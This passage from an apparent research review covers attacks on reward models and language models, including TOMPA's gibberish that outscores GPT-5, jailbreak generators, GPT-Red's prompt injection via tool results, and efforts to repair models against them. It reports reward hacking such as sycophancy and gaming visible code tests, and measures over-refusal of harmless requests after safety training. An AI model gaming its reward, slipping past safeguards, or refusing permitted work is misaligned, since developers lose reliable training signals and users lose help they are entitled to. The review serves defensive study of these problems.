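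After retraining, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, well within what chance could produce. But both reward models were already wrong on about a third of unaltered pairs before retraining, which is a much larger problem than the drop.

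The reward model had to be retrained from scratch. The team tried two quicker ways to correct the existing model by training it on its own errors, and neither worked. Fine-tuning it on the new variants alone cut its accuracy on BeaverTails from 68.8% to 51.5%, little better than guessing. Adding a term to keep the model's internal state from changing too much raised this only to 52.3%.

According to Gemini, responses from policies trained with the new reward models were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang also give examples in which the new reward model scores a harmless response much higher than the old one did. In one, the score of a factual answer to a question about a drug rises from −19.6 to 6.1. To show that the new model evaluates this answer better, they would need to compare its score with that of a worse answer to the same question.

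### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM and REFORM both start from a policy that writes ordinary language, which limits the errors they can find. Such a policy gives long strings of nonsense so little probability that it almost never produces one for the reward model to score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) gets around this limit with an attack called TOMPA.

TOMPA lets a language model write its response as usual, then replaces each token with another according to a fixed table. In one version, the table is a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In another, TOMPA looks up one model's token IDs in a different model's vocabulary. Both turn fluent text into nonsense. The target reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trains the language model on that score. The attack doesn't need the reward model's weights or a checking model.

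The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. The comparison used one GPT-5 answer to each of 100 prompts.

| Response | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answer | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| TOMPA, with another model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% |
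| TOMPA, with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the shuffled attack's average lead of 26.3 points gives odds of more than 200 billion to one that the gibberish is the better answer. The two versions of the attack also succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time on a related Qwen reward model, so the weakness isn't confined to one model.

The results for random tokens show that this reward model doesn't overrate all unfamiliar text. Before training, shuffled text scored −18.2 on average and beat GPT-5's answer only 1.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning found rare high-scoring patterns, some of which depended on length. In the version that used another model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored only about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30, so a test with short nonsense strings would have missed this error.

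A reward model that ranks first on RewardBench 2 chose the better response more often than its competitors did on the benchmark's items. That accuracy is useful for choosing among a few ordinary answers. But a policy in training can move away from such answers and might reach responses that the reward model badly overrates, which the benchmark is unlikely to include.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, however, is unlikely to end up at TOMPA's gibberish, because it penalizes moving away from the reference model, and Zhang and colleagues turned that penalty off. Suppose that the log probability under the reference model is −10,240 for a gibberish response, or −5 per token, and −1,000 for a fluent answer. With β at 0.01, a reward lead of 26.3 points adds 2,630 to the log odds of the gibberish, far less than its deficit of 9,240. The gibberish would win only if β were below about 0.003. The attack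 is therefore better evidence of how wrong a top-ranked reward model can be than of what a typical policy will learn.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack an adversarially trained reward model, and they leave training on TOMPA's examples to future work. Adv-RM's training might not help much against TOMPA, because the adversarial policy it uses mostly writes readable text. That policy did find some nonsense embedded in longer responses, but TOMPA's responses contain no meaningful language at all.

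### Does the repair hold against other attacks?

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training a reward model against one attack protects it from others. They point out that the Adv-RM paper didn't test its repaired models against standard attacks. Their own comparison doesn't include Adv-RM, only simpler kinds of adversarial training on a reward model with three billion parameters.

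Most of the methods make a small change to a response, such as swapping two words or inserting an unrelated sentence. If the altered copy scores higher than the original, training penalises the square of the difference. For example, an original score of 1.0 and an altered score of 1.5 would add 0.25 times a chosen weight to the loss. Another method, PGD, slightly shifts the numerical representations of all tokens in the direction that most increases the loss. Unlike the other methods, it also alters the prompt. The combined version uses all of these methods.

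To test the result, the team edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates at each step, until a candidate outscored the preferred response. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting failed attacks as 512 steps.

| Attack | Conventional training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and changes to word order | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
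| HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

The training helped a lot against the first two attacks in the table, but word swaps still nearly always succeeded after taking longer. Training on paraphrases, which Wu and colleagues had proposed, had little effect on any of the three attacks. An auditor who tested only HotFlip would greatly overestimate the repaired model's safety.

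The repaired reward models improved reinforcement learning. With a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, Gemini preferred the policy trained on the medium-strength repaired model in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained on the conventional model in 42.6%. With twice the penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The policies trained on the repaired models also stayed closer to the reference model. These gains are statistically significant but small. A more strongly trained reward model had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the conventional one, yet it produced policies just as good as those from the medium version. Loss on ordinary comparisons was again a poor predictor of how well a reward model works as a training target.

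Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, provide a more direct outside test of Adv-RM, using it as a baseline for their own method. They train one model, the Hacker, to get high rewards, and a classifier, the Auditor, to detect when it does so by exploiting errors. The Auditor sees the reward model's internal state, not just its score. Later, when a new policy trains on the original reward, a response that looks like an exploit loses most of its reward:

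adjusted reward = reward · (Auditor's probability that the response is genuine)^γ

With γ at 2, a reward of 10 falls to 8.1 if the Auditor's probability is 0.9 and to 0.4 if it is 0.2. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Policy trained on | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming |
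|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Original reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM cut both problems by about 20 points, but many exploits remained and helpfulness also fell. Before reinforcement learning, the sycophancy rate was 34.1% and the code-gaming rate only 3.8%. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining exploits to errors that Adv-RM's reward models share. If annotators often prefer answers that agree with the user, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to overrate such answers, so their scores for those answers won't diverge. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

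Beigi and colleagues also argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor works throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen while the new policy trains, just like a repaired reward model, so the difference is less clear than they suggest. The Auditor's advantage may come from its access to the reward model's internal state, or from being a separate network with a single task. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison, because the designers of the winning method also ran the rival methods.

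### Who decides that an adversarial response is bad?

Every repair depends on correctly labeling the response found by the search. If the label is wrong, retraining introduces a new error into the reward model, using examples that have a strong effect on training.

Adv-RM's labels come from the checking model, but the adversarial policy is also rewarded for finding that model's mistakes. When λ is 10, the policy gains as much reward from a response that the checking model scores one point too low as from one that the target reward model scores ten points too high. REFORM's searches show that good responses with very low scores can be found. Some of Adv-RM's supposedly bad responses could therefore be good ones that the checking model scored too low.

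The human checks suggest that this is not the usual case. People agreed with the label every time for Skywork and 79% of the time for the largest Nemotron model. At the lower rate, about 210 of 1,000 added pairs would have labels that people don't endorse, though not all of these would be reversed, because the annotators could also rate two responses as similar. But Bukharin and colleagues collected these judgements in their attacks on public reward models, not on the pairs they used to retrain their own, so the error rate in the retraining pairs, which matters most, is unknown.

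Random errors at this rate would only weaken the correct ranking. But adversarial responses are not very diverse, so the errors may be far from random. If the checking model is wrong about one type of response, every pair of that type will have the wrong label.

REFORM labels a variant as good because it came from a policy trained to give preferred answers. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini and GPT-4 check how well the variants kept their intended class, but they didn't have people relabel the variants before retraining. They also allow developers to replace the trained policy with one steered by the reward model. The labels would then depend partly on the model whose errors they are meant to correct.

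In one of REFORM's printed examples, the prompt asks for something to put in a person's shampoo as a prank. The original preferred answer suggests harmless things such as glitter, and the rejected one suggests dirt and cat litter. REFORM's "preferred" variant is a rambling, misspelled refusal. It may be better than the rejected answer, but a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to encourage over-refusal. Gemini's harmfulness scale gives its best score to a complete refusal, so it wouldn't catch this mistake.

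Tamber and colleagues assume that a random edit shouldn't raise a response's score, and that a rejected response should score below the preferred one no matter how an attack edits it. They use these assumptions instead of judging whether a response is harmful or unhelpful. The assumptions are reasonable for a single typo or an irrelevant sentence, but much less safe after hundreds of word swaps, which could turn a wrong answer into a right one. The 97% success rate for plausible word swaps may include some responses that the swaps improved, and nobody checked how many.

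Beigi and colleagues had a firmer basis for some of their labels because they could measure whether code passed hidden tests or whether an answer stayed correct. They also built an automatic filter that doesn't require such measurements. It compares the Hacker's response with a preferred and a rejected response from the original data:

excess = (Hacker's score − preferred score) / (preferred score − rejected score), or 0 if this is negative

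suspicion = (1 − alignment) · excess

Alignment measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's response matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's internal state. Suppose the preferred, rejected and Hacker's responses score 2, 1 and 4, so the excess is 2. If alignment is 0.9, the suspicion is only 0.2, because the Hacker's response seems better in the usual way. If alignment is 0.2, the suspicion is 1.6.

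An Auditor trained with this filter had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for one trained on labels verified by measurement and 0.74 for one that treated every Hacker response as an exploit. The filter seems to work about as well as verified labels in these three tasks, but it can't detect errors in the preference data themselves, because those errors lie in the "usual" direction. The test may also have been too easy. The genuine responses came from the dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising where a response came from.

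Gibberish is the easiest case to label. Zhang and colleagues report no human study, but a string of unrelated code words is plainly not a story about a girl and her dog. A developer could add thousands of such pairs with little risk of mislabelling, though a simple filter for unreadable text might work just as well. Fluent responses are much harder. A flattering answer or a confident mistake can fool people, and language-model judges may share the reward model's weaknesses.

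People can catch a serious problem by inspecting a random sample of pairs. If they examine 59 pairs drawn at random from a new batch and find no wrong labels, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the batch is mislabelled. For a batch of 1,000, this check takes few resources compared with hundreds of GPU-hours. Sampling separately from each type of adversarial response would also help catch errors that occur together.

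## Can the language model be repaired with the prompts that broke it?

Xie and colleagues built ReMiss to find jailbreaks, and they propose no way to repair the models it breaks. The natural next step is to train the model on these prompts until it answers them safely. Several teams have done this with prompts from other generators. Their models usually resist the attack used in training very well, but other attacks less well.

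### Training on a fixed set of prompts

Paulus and colleagues tried the simplest version of this repair in 2024 with AdvPrompter. They generated 2,000 adversarial prompts each for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, paired every prompt with a refusal, and fine-tuned each model on its own pairs. The models learned by imitating the refusals, so the experiment needed no reward. The table gives results in percent, with attack success rates measured on AdvBench's validation instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

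| Model | ASR@6, before → after | ASR@1, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.8 → 3.8 | 43.3 → 0.9 | 47.1 → 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.3 → 1.9 | 58.7 → 0.0 | 59.4 → 59.1 |

These success rates are for the generator as it was before the repair. When Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter further against the repaired models, it was about a third as successful as it had been against the originals. This threefold reduction is useful but much smaller than the 48-fold drop in Vicuna's ASR@1, so most of the apparent gain was resistance to the kind of prompts the generator wrote before its further training.

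The measurements also overstate the repair's success, because fine-tuning taught the models to write the stock phrases that keyword matching counts as refusals. A model trained on 2,000 refusals and no harmless requests may also start refusing harmless requests, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal. Paulus and colleagues didn't report a test that would. They suggested alternating between training the attacker and the target, but left that to future work.

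### Training attacker and defender together

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a method called Self-RedTeam to train one language model as both attacker and defender at the same time. As the attacker, the model rewrites a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, to make it harder to handle. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender. The model reasons before each turn, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

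A classifier called WildGuard then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmful, and another depending on whether it refuses when it should. The attacker gets the opposite. If each amount is one point, the main outcomes are as follows.

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
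|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that doesn't refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refused everything would average one point on an even mix of requests, while one that always responded correctly would average two. The attacker also loses points for turning a harmless request into a harmful one or the reverse, which keeps the mix balanced. Liu and colleagues add ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers, because the game alone made the model worse at conversation.

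The table shows attack success rates in percent for two of the five trained models. The first three tests use collections of ready-made adversarial prompts. The other three run a new attack against each model.

| Test | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 → 37.2 | 67.5 → 21.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 → 8.0 | 23.7 → 9.4 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 → 6.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 |
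| PAIR | 21.8 → 10.8 | – |
| AutoDAN | 17.0 → 10.5 | – |
| X-Teaming | 76 → 66 | – |

Training used none of the last three attacks, so they are the best test of whether the repair generalises. In PAIR, a language model revises its prompt after seeing each response. The AutoDAN used here is a genetic algorithm and shares only its name with the attack in the ReMiss comparison. The success rates of PAIR and this AutoDAN fell by 38% to 51% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, which Self-RedTeam's single-turn game doesn't cover. It still succeeded on 33 of 50 harmful behaviours, down from 38.

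The safety improvement of "up to 95%" claimed in the abstract matches the result for plain harmful requests to Llama, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. For disguised requests, the improvement was usually closer to half.

Training the attacker and defender together through self-play makes the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% with self-play. Once the defender learns to resist one tactic, the attacker has to find another.

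It is harder to tell whether this variety makes the defender safer. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on fixed data. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the defender trained on fixed data still failed on 50.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 37.2% for self-play. But judging by their description, the fixed data contained only plain requests, so a fairer test of simultaneous training would use a fixed set of adversarial prompts. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods were also almost equal on HarmBench, at 15.9% for fixed data and 16.1% for self-play.

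*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) suggests that the attacker's ability affects how robust the defender becomes. A defender with 7 billion parameters became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one its own size. Its scores for knowledge, reasoning and following instructions hardly changed.

### Self-play at OpenAI

OpenAI ran the largest published experiment of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker mainly learned prompt injection, or planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

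GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5. It can test an attack on the defender, study the response and revise the attack before submitting a final version. To keep the attacks realistic, Wallace and colleagues let it change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so they trained it against many different defenders at once.

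OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. It held out the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best one. When GPT-Red made new attacks in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. After a person corrected one grading error, none of the competition's human-written attacks counted as successful.

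The paper reports its most striking improvement on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red because the two models differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment on a smaller model is better evidence. In it, defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

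GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so the results are weaker evidence about those jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal, but they give no figures for it.

Prompt injection is an easier setting for this kind of training because a program can often check the outcome, such as whether a secret number appeared in the answer. Even so, the attackers found errors in the checks. In one task, the rules banned symbols and pictograms, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program would count a normal Chinese reply as a violation. The attacker was looking for failures in the policy, but its prompt exposed a misspecified reward.

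### When the reward approves of the harmful answer

A learned reward can make the same kind of error about harm, where it is much harder to notice. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer to an adversarial prompt 40% of the time and refuses 60% of the time. A developer adds the prompt to the training set and continues reinforcement learning with β at 1, using the current policy as the reference model. If the reward model scores the refusal 1.5 points higher, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 13% of the time. If it scores the harmful answer 1.5 points higher, training makes the failure worse, and the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 75% of the time.

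Self-play doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker wins only when the judge labels the answer harmful. If WildGuard labels both a disguised harmful request and the harmful answer to it as harmless, the payoff table gives the defender two points and takes two from the attacker. The attacker therefore learns to avoid prompts that fool the judge, which are the prompts where the reward needs correcting.

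Liu and colleagues give some evidence that such errors don't explain their gains. Models trained with WildGuard also did better when other judges scored their answers. A second classifier, Qwen3Guard, worked slightly better than WildGuard as the training judge. This shows that the improvement is real on average, but it doesn't identify the prompts that a judge gets wrong.

### Three kinds of failure

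*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures in the policy and the reward model together. It uses a separate language model, the Safety Mentor, to write adversarial prompts. The Safety Mentor combines a harmful topic with a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic, and presents the result as an ordinary professional request. It also writes one harmful and one safe response to each prompt.

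ARES then runs two tests on each prompt. In the first, the policy answers the prompt, and a language-model judge rates the answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (extremely harmful). In the second, the reward model scores the mentor's two responses, which shows whether it would prefer the harmful one even if the policy never wrote it. The results determine how ARES uses each prompt.

| Failure | Policy | Reward model | Data used to retrain |
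|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Answers safely | Scores harmful text too high | Reward model |
| Type B | Answers harmfully | Scores harmful text low | Policy |
| Type C | Answers harmfully | Scores harmful text too high | Both |

Type C is the case where further training can reinforce the harm. Liang and colleagues define it in two slightly different ways. They test the reward model on the mentor's harmful response, but later describe type C as the reward model overrating the policy's own answer. A reward model could overrate one of these texts and score the other correctly, so the choice of definition affects which prompts belong in the last row.

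The search first chooses all prompt components equally often. After 500 rounds, it favours components that have led to failures, along with others from the same category. A cap on the weights keeps any one component from dominating. The search stops after finding 4,000 failures.

ARES first repairs the reward model by training it on preference pairs from types A and C. It then uses the repaired reward model to train the policy on prompts from types B and C. If the policy were trained first, it would learn from a reward that still contained the errors, and the developer would have to train the policy again. Both stages also include general helpfulness data and FalseReject, a dataset meant to discourage over-refusal.

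### What repairing both models achieves

Liang and colleagues tested ARES on Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They compared it with the same two-stage training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset of 10,800 preference pairs. The table gives percentages. The safety rate is the share of answers to harmful prompts that the judge rates 0.

| Test | Before safety training | PKU-SafeRLHF data | ARES |
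|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate on StrongREJECT | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| Safety rate on HarmBench | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| Safety rate on PKU-SafeRLHF | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 48 | 61 | 56 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 80 | 77 | 82 |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods | 75 | 71 | 73 |

Training with ARES produced a safer model than training on the general data on all three safety tests, including the one that goes with the general dataset, and it used fewer than half as many examples. It had little effect on ability. The rise in MMLU mostly reverses the drop from helpfulness training, which had lowered the original model's score from 57 to 48.

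Choosing components adaptively also helped. With uniform sampling instead, the safety rate was 91% on StrongREJECT and 88% on HarmBench, no better than with the general dataset. The choice of mentor mattered little, since one from a different model family gave almost the same results.

The repaired reward model also improved on an especially difficult safety subset of RewardBench, where its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Its accuracy on ordinary chat and reasoning hardly changed.

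Repairing the reward model probably helps the policy, though this has to be inferred by comparing separate experiments in the paper. When Liang and colleagues trained only the policy, using the original reward model and 3,000 ARES prompts, the safety rate on HarmBench was 86%. The full method, which also repairs the reward model, reached 91% with only 2,000 samples and 95% with 4,000.

Training only the policy, with the unrepaired reward model, raised the HarmBench safety rate from 75% to 86%. This also counts against their strongest claim, that such training would "perpetuate the systemic weaknesses" and keep reinforcing unsafe behaviour. The original reward model must have ranked most of the relevant answers correctly. Training may still have reinforced harmful answers to type C prompts, but an average over the whole benchmark would hide this.

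Liang and colleagues don't report how many failures belonged to each type, so it is unclear how common type C is. Repairing the policy alone might be enough for most purposes if type C made up 2% of the failures, but the case for repairing the reward model first would be much stronger if it made up 40%. They could test the claim directly by training the policy with each reward model and comparing its answers to the type C prompts. They also didn't test the reverse order of repair.

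In a second round of attacks on the repaired system, the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This drop is larger than the threefold one for AdvPrompter's renewed attack, but the two tests aren't equivalent because AdvPrompter could learn new suffixes after the repair, whereas the Safety Mentor was limited to the same topics, personas, goals and tactics that had supplied the training data.

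Liang and colleagues note that ARES covers only single-turn text and isn't designed to defend against optimised suffixes such as GCG's. ReMiss also uses optimised suffixes, though more readable ones, so nobody has yet shown that ARES would repair the errors ReMiss finds. The models are also small, and a larger policy might fail in ways that an 8-billion-parameter mentor can't provoke, or need a different amount of data.

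The safety scores also depend on a language model, which acts as the judge. Three security researchers checked 100 of its ratings and agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. A judge model from another developer gave similar results. These checks suggest that the judge follows its instructions consistently, but those instructions reserve a score of 0 for a complete refusal, and the researchers used the same standard. An answer that declined the harmful part of a request and helped with the rest could therefore count as unsafe.

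### The cost in refusals

Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, an earlier method that trains a model against disturbances to its internal state. It nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but the model then complied with only one of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest that are worded to look unsafe (0.4%, down from 92.4%).

XSTest can also miss the problem. After Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model by self-play without private reasoning, it complied with 98.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts. But its compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests written in the style of a jailbreak fell from 98.4% before training to 52.8%. The model had apparently learned to refuse many harmless requests because they looked like attacks.

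With private reasoning and the additional fine-tuning, compliance on these disguised harmless requests was much better, at 93.6%, but refusals still rose from 1.6% to 6.4%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. Refusals roughly quadrupled in both models, which is easy to overlook when the results are reported as compliance rates above 90%.

ARES's result on XSTest looks mild by comparison. The rise from 7% to 10% is about seven or eight prompts, which could be chance. But the repaired reward model also shifted toward refusal. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on XSTest prompts that should be answered and rose from 95.5% to 100% on those that should be refused.

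One of the ARES ablations shows the trade-off between safety and refusing harmless prompts. Without the FalseReject data, the safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 97% to 99%, but the model refused 19% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 10%.

XSTest may also be the wrong test for ARES. The Safety Mentor presents harmful requests as routine messages from lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals. A policy trained on thousands of these might start to refuse legitimate questions from real professionals. To check this, researchers could use the same personas, goals and tactics with harmless topics and count the refusals.

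### Can repeated repair ever finish the job?

Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play training reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender's answer to every possible prompt would be safe. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's reward at −1. The defender could do better by refusing everything, which earns at least 0, so the two strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

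The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the defender answers a prompt safely 80% of the time, earning 0.5 points, and unsafely the rest of the time, earning −1. Its average reward is 0.2, which is better than refusing, so the contradiction in the proof doesn't arise. For a sampling model, the proof guarantees only that the average reward at each prompt isn't negative. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the reward model misses. And as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

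*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Wolf, Wies and colleagues, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. Their argument treats the model as a mixture of two parts:

P(text) = w · P_harmful(text) + (1 − w) · P_safe(text)

Here w is the weight of the harmful part before anyone writes a prompt. As the prompt gets longer, each sentence is evidence about which part the model should continue from. Suppose each sentence in the style of the harmful part raises the log odds of that part by d on average. After n such sentences,

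log odds of the harmful part ≈ log( w / (1 − w) ) + n · d

However small w is, a long enough prompt makes the harmful part more likely than the safe one. If d is 1 and w is one in a thousand, this takes about seven sentences. If w is a thousand times smaller, it takes only twice as many, about 14.

An attacker could therefore offset repeated repair by writing a longer prompt. Suppose each round reduced w by a factor of 15, about the same factor by which ARES reduced its discovery rate. The discovery rate isn't a measurement of w, so this is only an illustration. With d at 1, each round would force the attacker to write about 2.7 more sentences. Ten rounds would make the harmful part more than 500 billion times rarer, but the attacker could make up for that with about 27 more sentences, which would easily fit in the prompt of a model that can read a whole book.

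The argument assumes that the harmful part has some weight to begin with and remains harmful however the conversation continues. It also assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable, so that every new sentence provides more evidence, and that the attacker can send a long enough prompt without a filter stopping it. A language model that gives every possible string a tiny probability doesn't necessarily meet these assumptions, because a harmful string could be possible without belonging to a coherent harmful part that a prompt can bring out.

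A developer can reply that good training changes the parts themselves as well as their weights. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which teaches the model to leave the harmful part after entering it. This conflicts with the assumption that the harmful part stays harmful. Training could also reduce d by teaching the model to treat harmful-looking text in a prompt as weaker evidence about how to continue. If d fell from 1 to 0.01, the seven-sentence prompt would have to be about 700 sentences long.

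Wolf's theorem shows that a prompt exists, but an attacker may not be able to find it easily. The theorem also applies to the model alone, and a developer can limit attempts, monitor accounts and add a separate filter, which can easily catch a long prompt full of harmful text. But attackers don't need the theorem's long prompts if short ones work, and PAIR still succeeded against the repaired 14-billion-parameter Qwen model about 11% of the time.

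The two theorems are compatible because they describe different cases. Liu and colleagues describe an ideal end point at which the reward model classifies no answer to any prompt as unsafe, while Wolf and colleagues describe models in which harmful behaviour is rarer but still possible. Wolf's case is more realistic, since every repaired model discussed here still fails some attacks. Liang and colleagues also accept some remaining failures in practice. They expect that removing the last 4.3% of failures would sharply increase over-refusal, because many of those cases are ambiguous, but they didn't run further rounds to check.

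A developer who repeats the repair can still make attacks harder, and can measure by how much. After each round, the developer should give a newly trained attacker the same budget as the last one, and record how many attempts it needs and how long its successful prompts are. If the model refuses harmless requests more often after a round but is barely harder to attack, that round has probably done more harm than good.

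## What do the findings say about models in use now?

The evidence for ReMiss, AdvPrompter and ARES comes mainly from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. These methods' success rates are a poor guide to models in use in late 2026, which are often much larger and have had more safety training. Many of the rates also overstated the harm at the time because of how researchers counted successes.

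### Answers that don't refuse and don't help

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared keyword matching, which only looks for refusal phrases, with human judgement. Five annotators rated 1,361 answers, and the team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (least jailbroken) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Keyword matching scored the answers 0.484 too high on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively (−0.39) with the annotators' ranking.

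Part of the reason is that jailbreaks make answers worse. Souly and colleagues ran 37 of them on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its safety behaviour, so it had no refusals to bypass. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. GPT-4o also got more harmless multiple-choice questions wrong when the team wrapped them in those jailbreaks.

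Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

Each rating runs from 0 to 1. A response that agrees to the request but contains nothing useful might get 0 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness, for an overall score of 0.125, whereas keyword matching would count it as a full success. StrongREJECT's scores were 0.012 too high on average. Its mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, was 0.077, compared with 0.580 for keyword matching.

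*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for individual attacks. The researchers ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the answers both with keyword matching and with a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives some of the success rates in percent, with keyword matching first.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
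|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 92 / 2 | 100 / 6 |
| GCG | 34 / 18 | 90 / 34 |
| AutoDAN (genetic version) | 4 / 0 | 100 / 64 |
| PAIR | 88 / 8 | 96 / 34 |
| Persuasion | 26 / 22 | 92 / 100 |

Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching can also miss harmful answers, as it did with persuasion, perhaps because some of them include an apology or a warning. The team didn't check the Qwen3 judge against human judgments, so its figures can't be taken as the true rates either.

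GCG is the closest of these attacks to ReMiss, since both add a suffix to the request. GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell by almost two thirds under the stricter judge. ReMiss's near-perfect keyword score on the same model could drop substantially too, although its suffixes are more readable and may degrade the answers less.

An unreliable judge is more likely to report a false success when each request is tried many times. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without a jailbreak. The attack success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. If a judge mistook 1% of harmless answers for successful attacks and checked 100 harmless answers per request, it would report at least one false success for 63% of requests.

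Better judges are now available. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six on two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, agreed with the human labels most often, at 92.3% on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were close behind. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures in the human labels. JADES's designers built the first set, which might have favoured it, but JADES also came first on the second, which the designers of a competing judge built. Both sets are in English and contain answers from older models, so a judge should still be checked on answers from the model being tested.

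### A safety score that ranked attacks backwards

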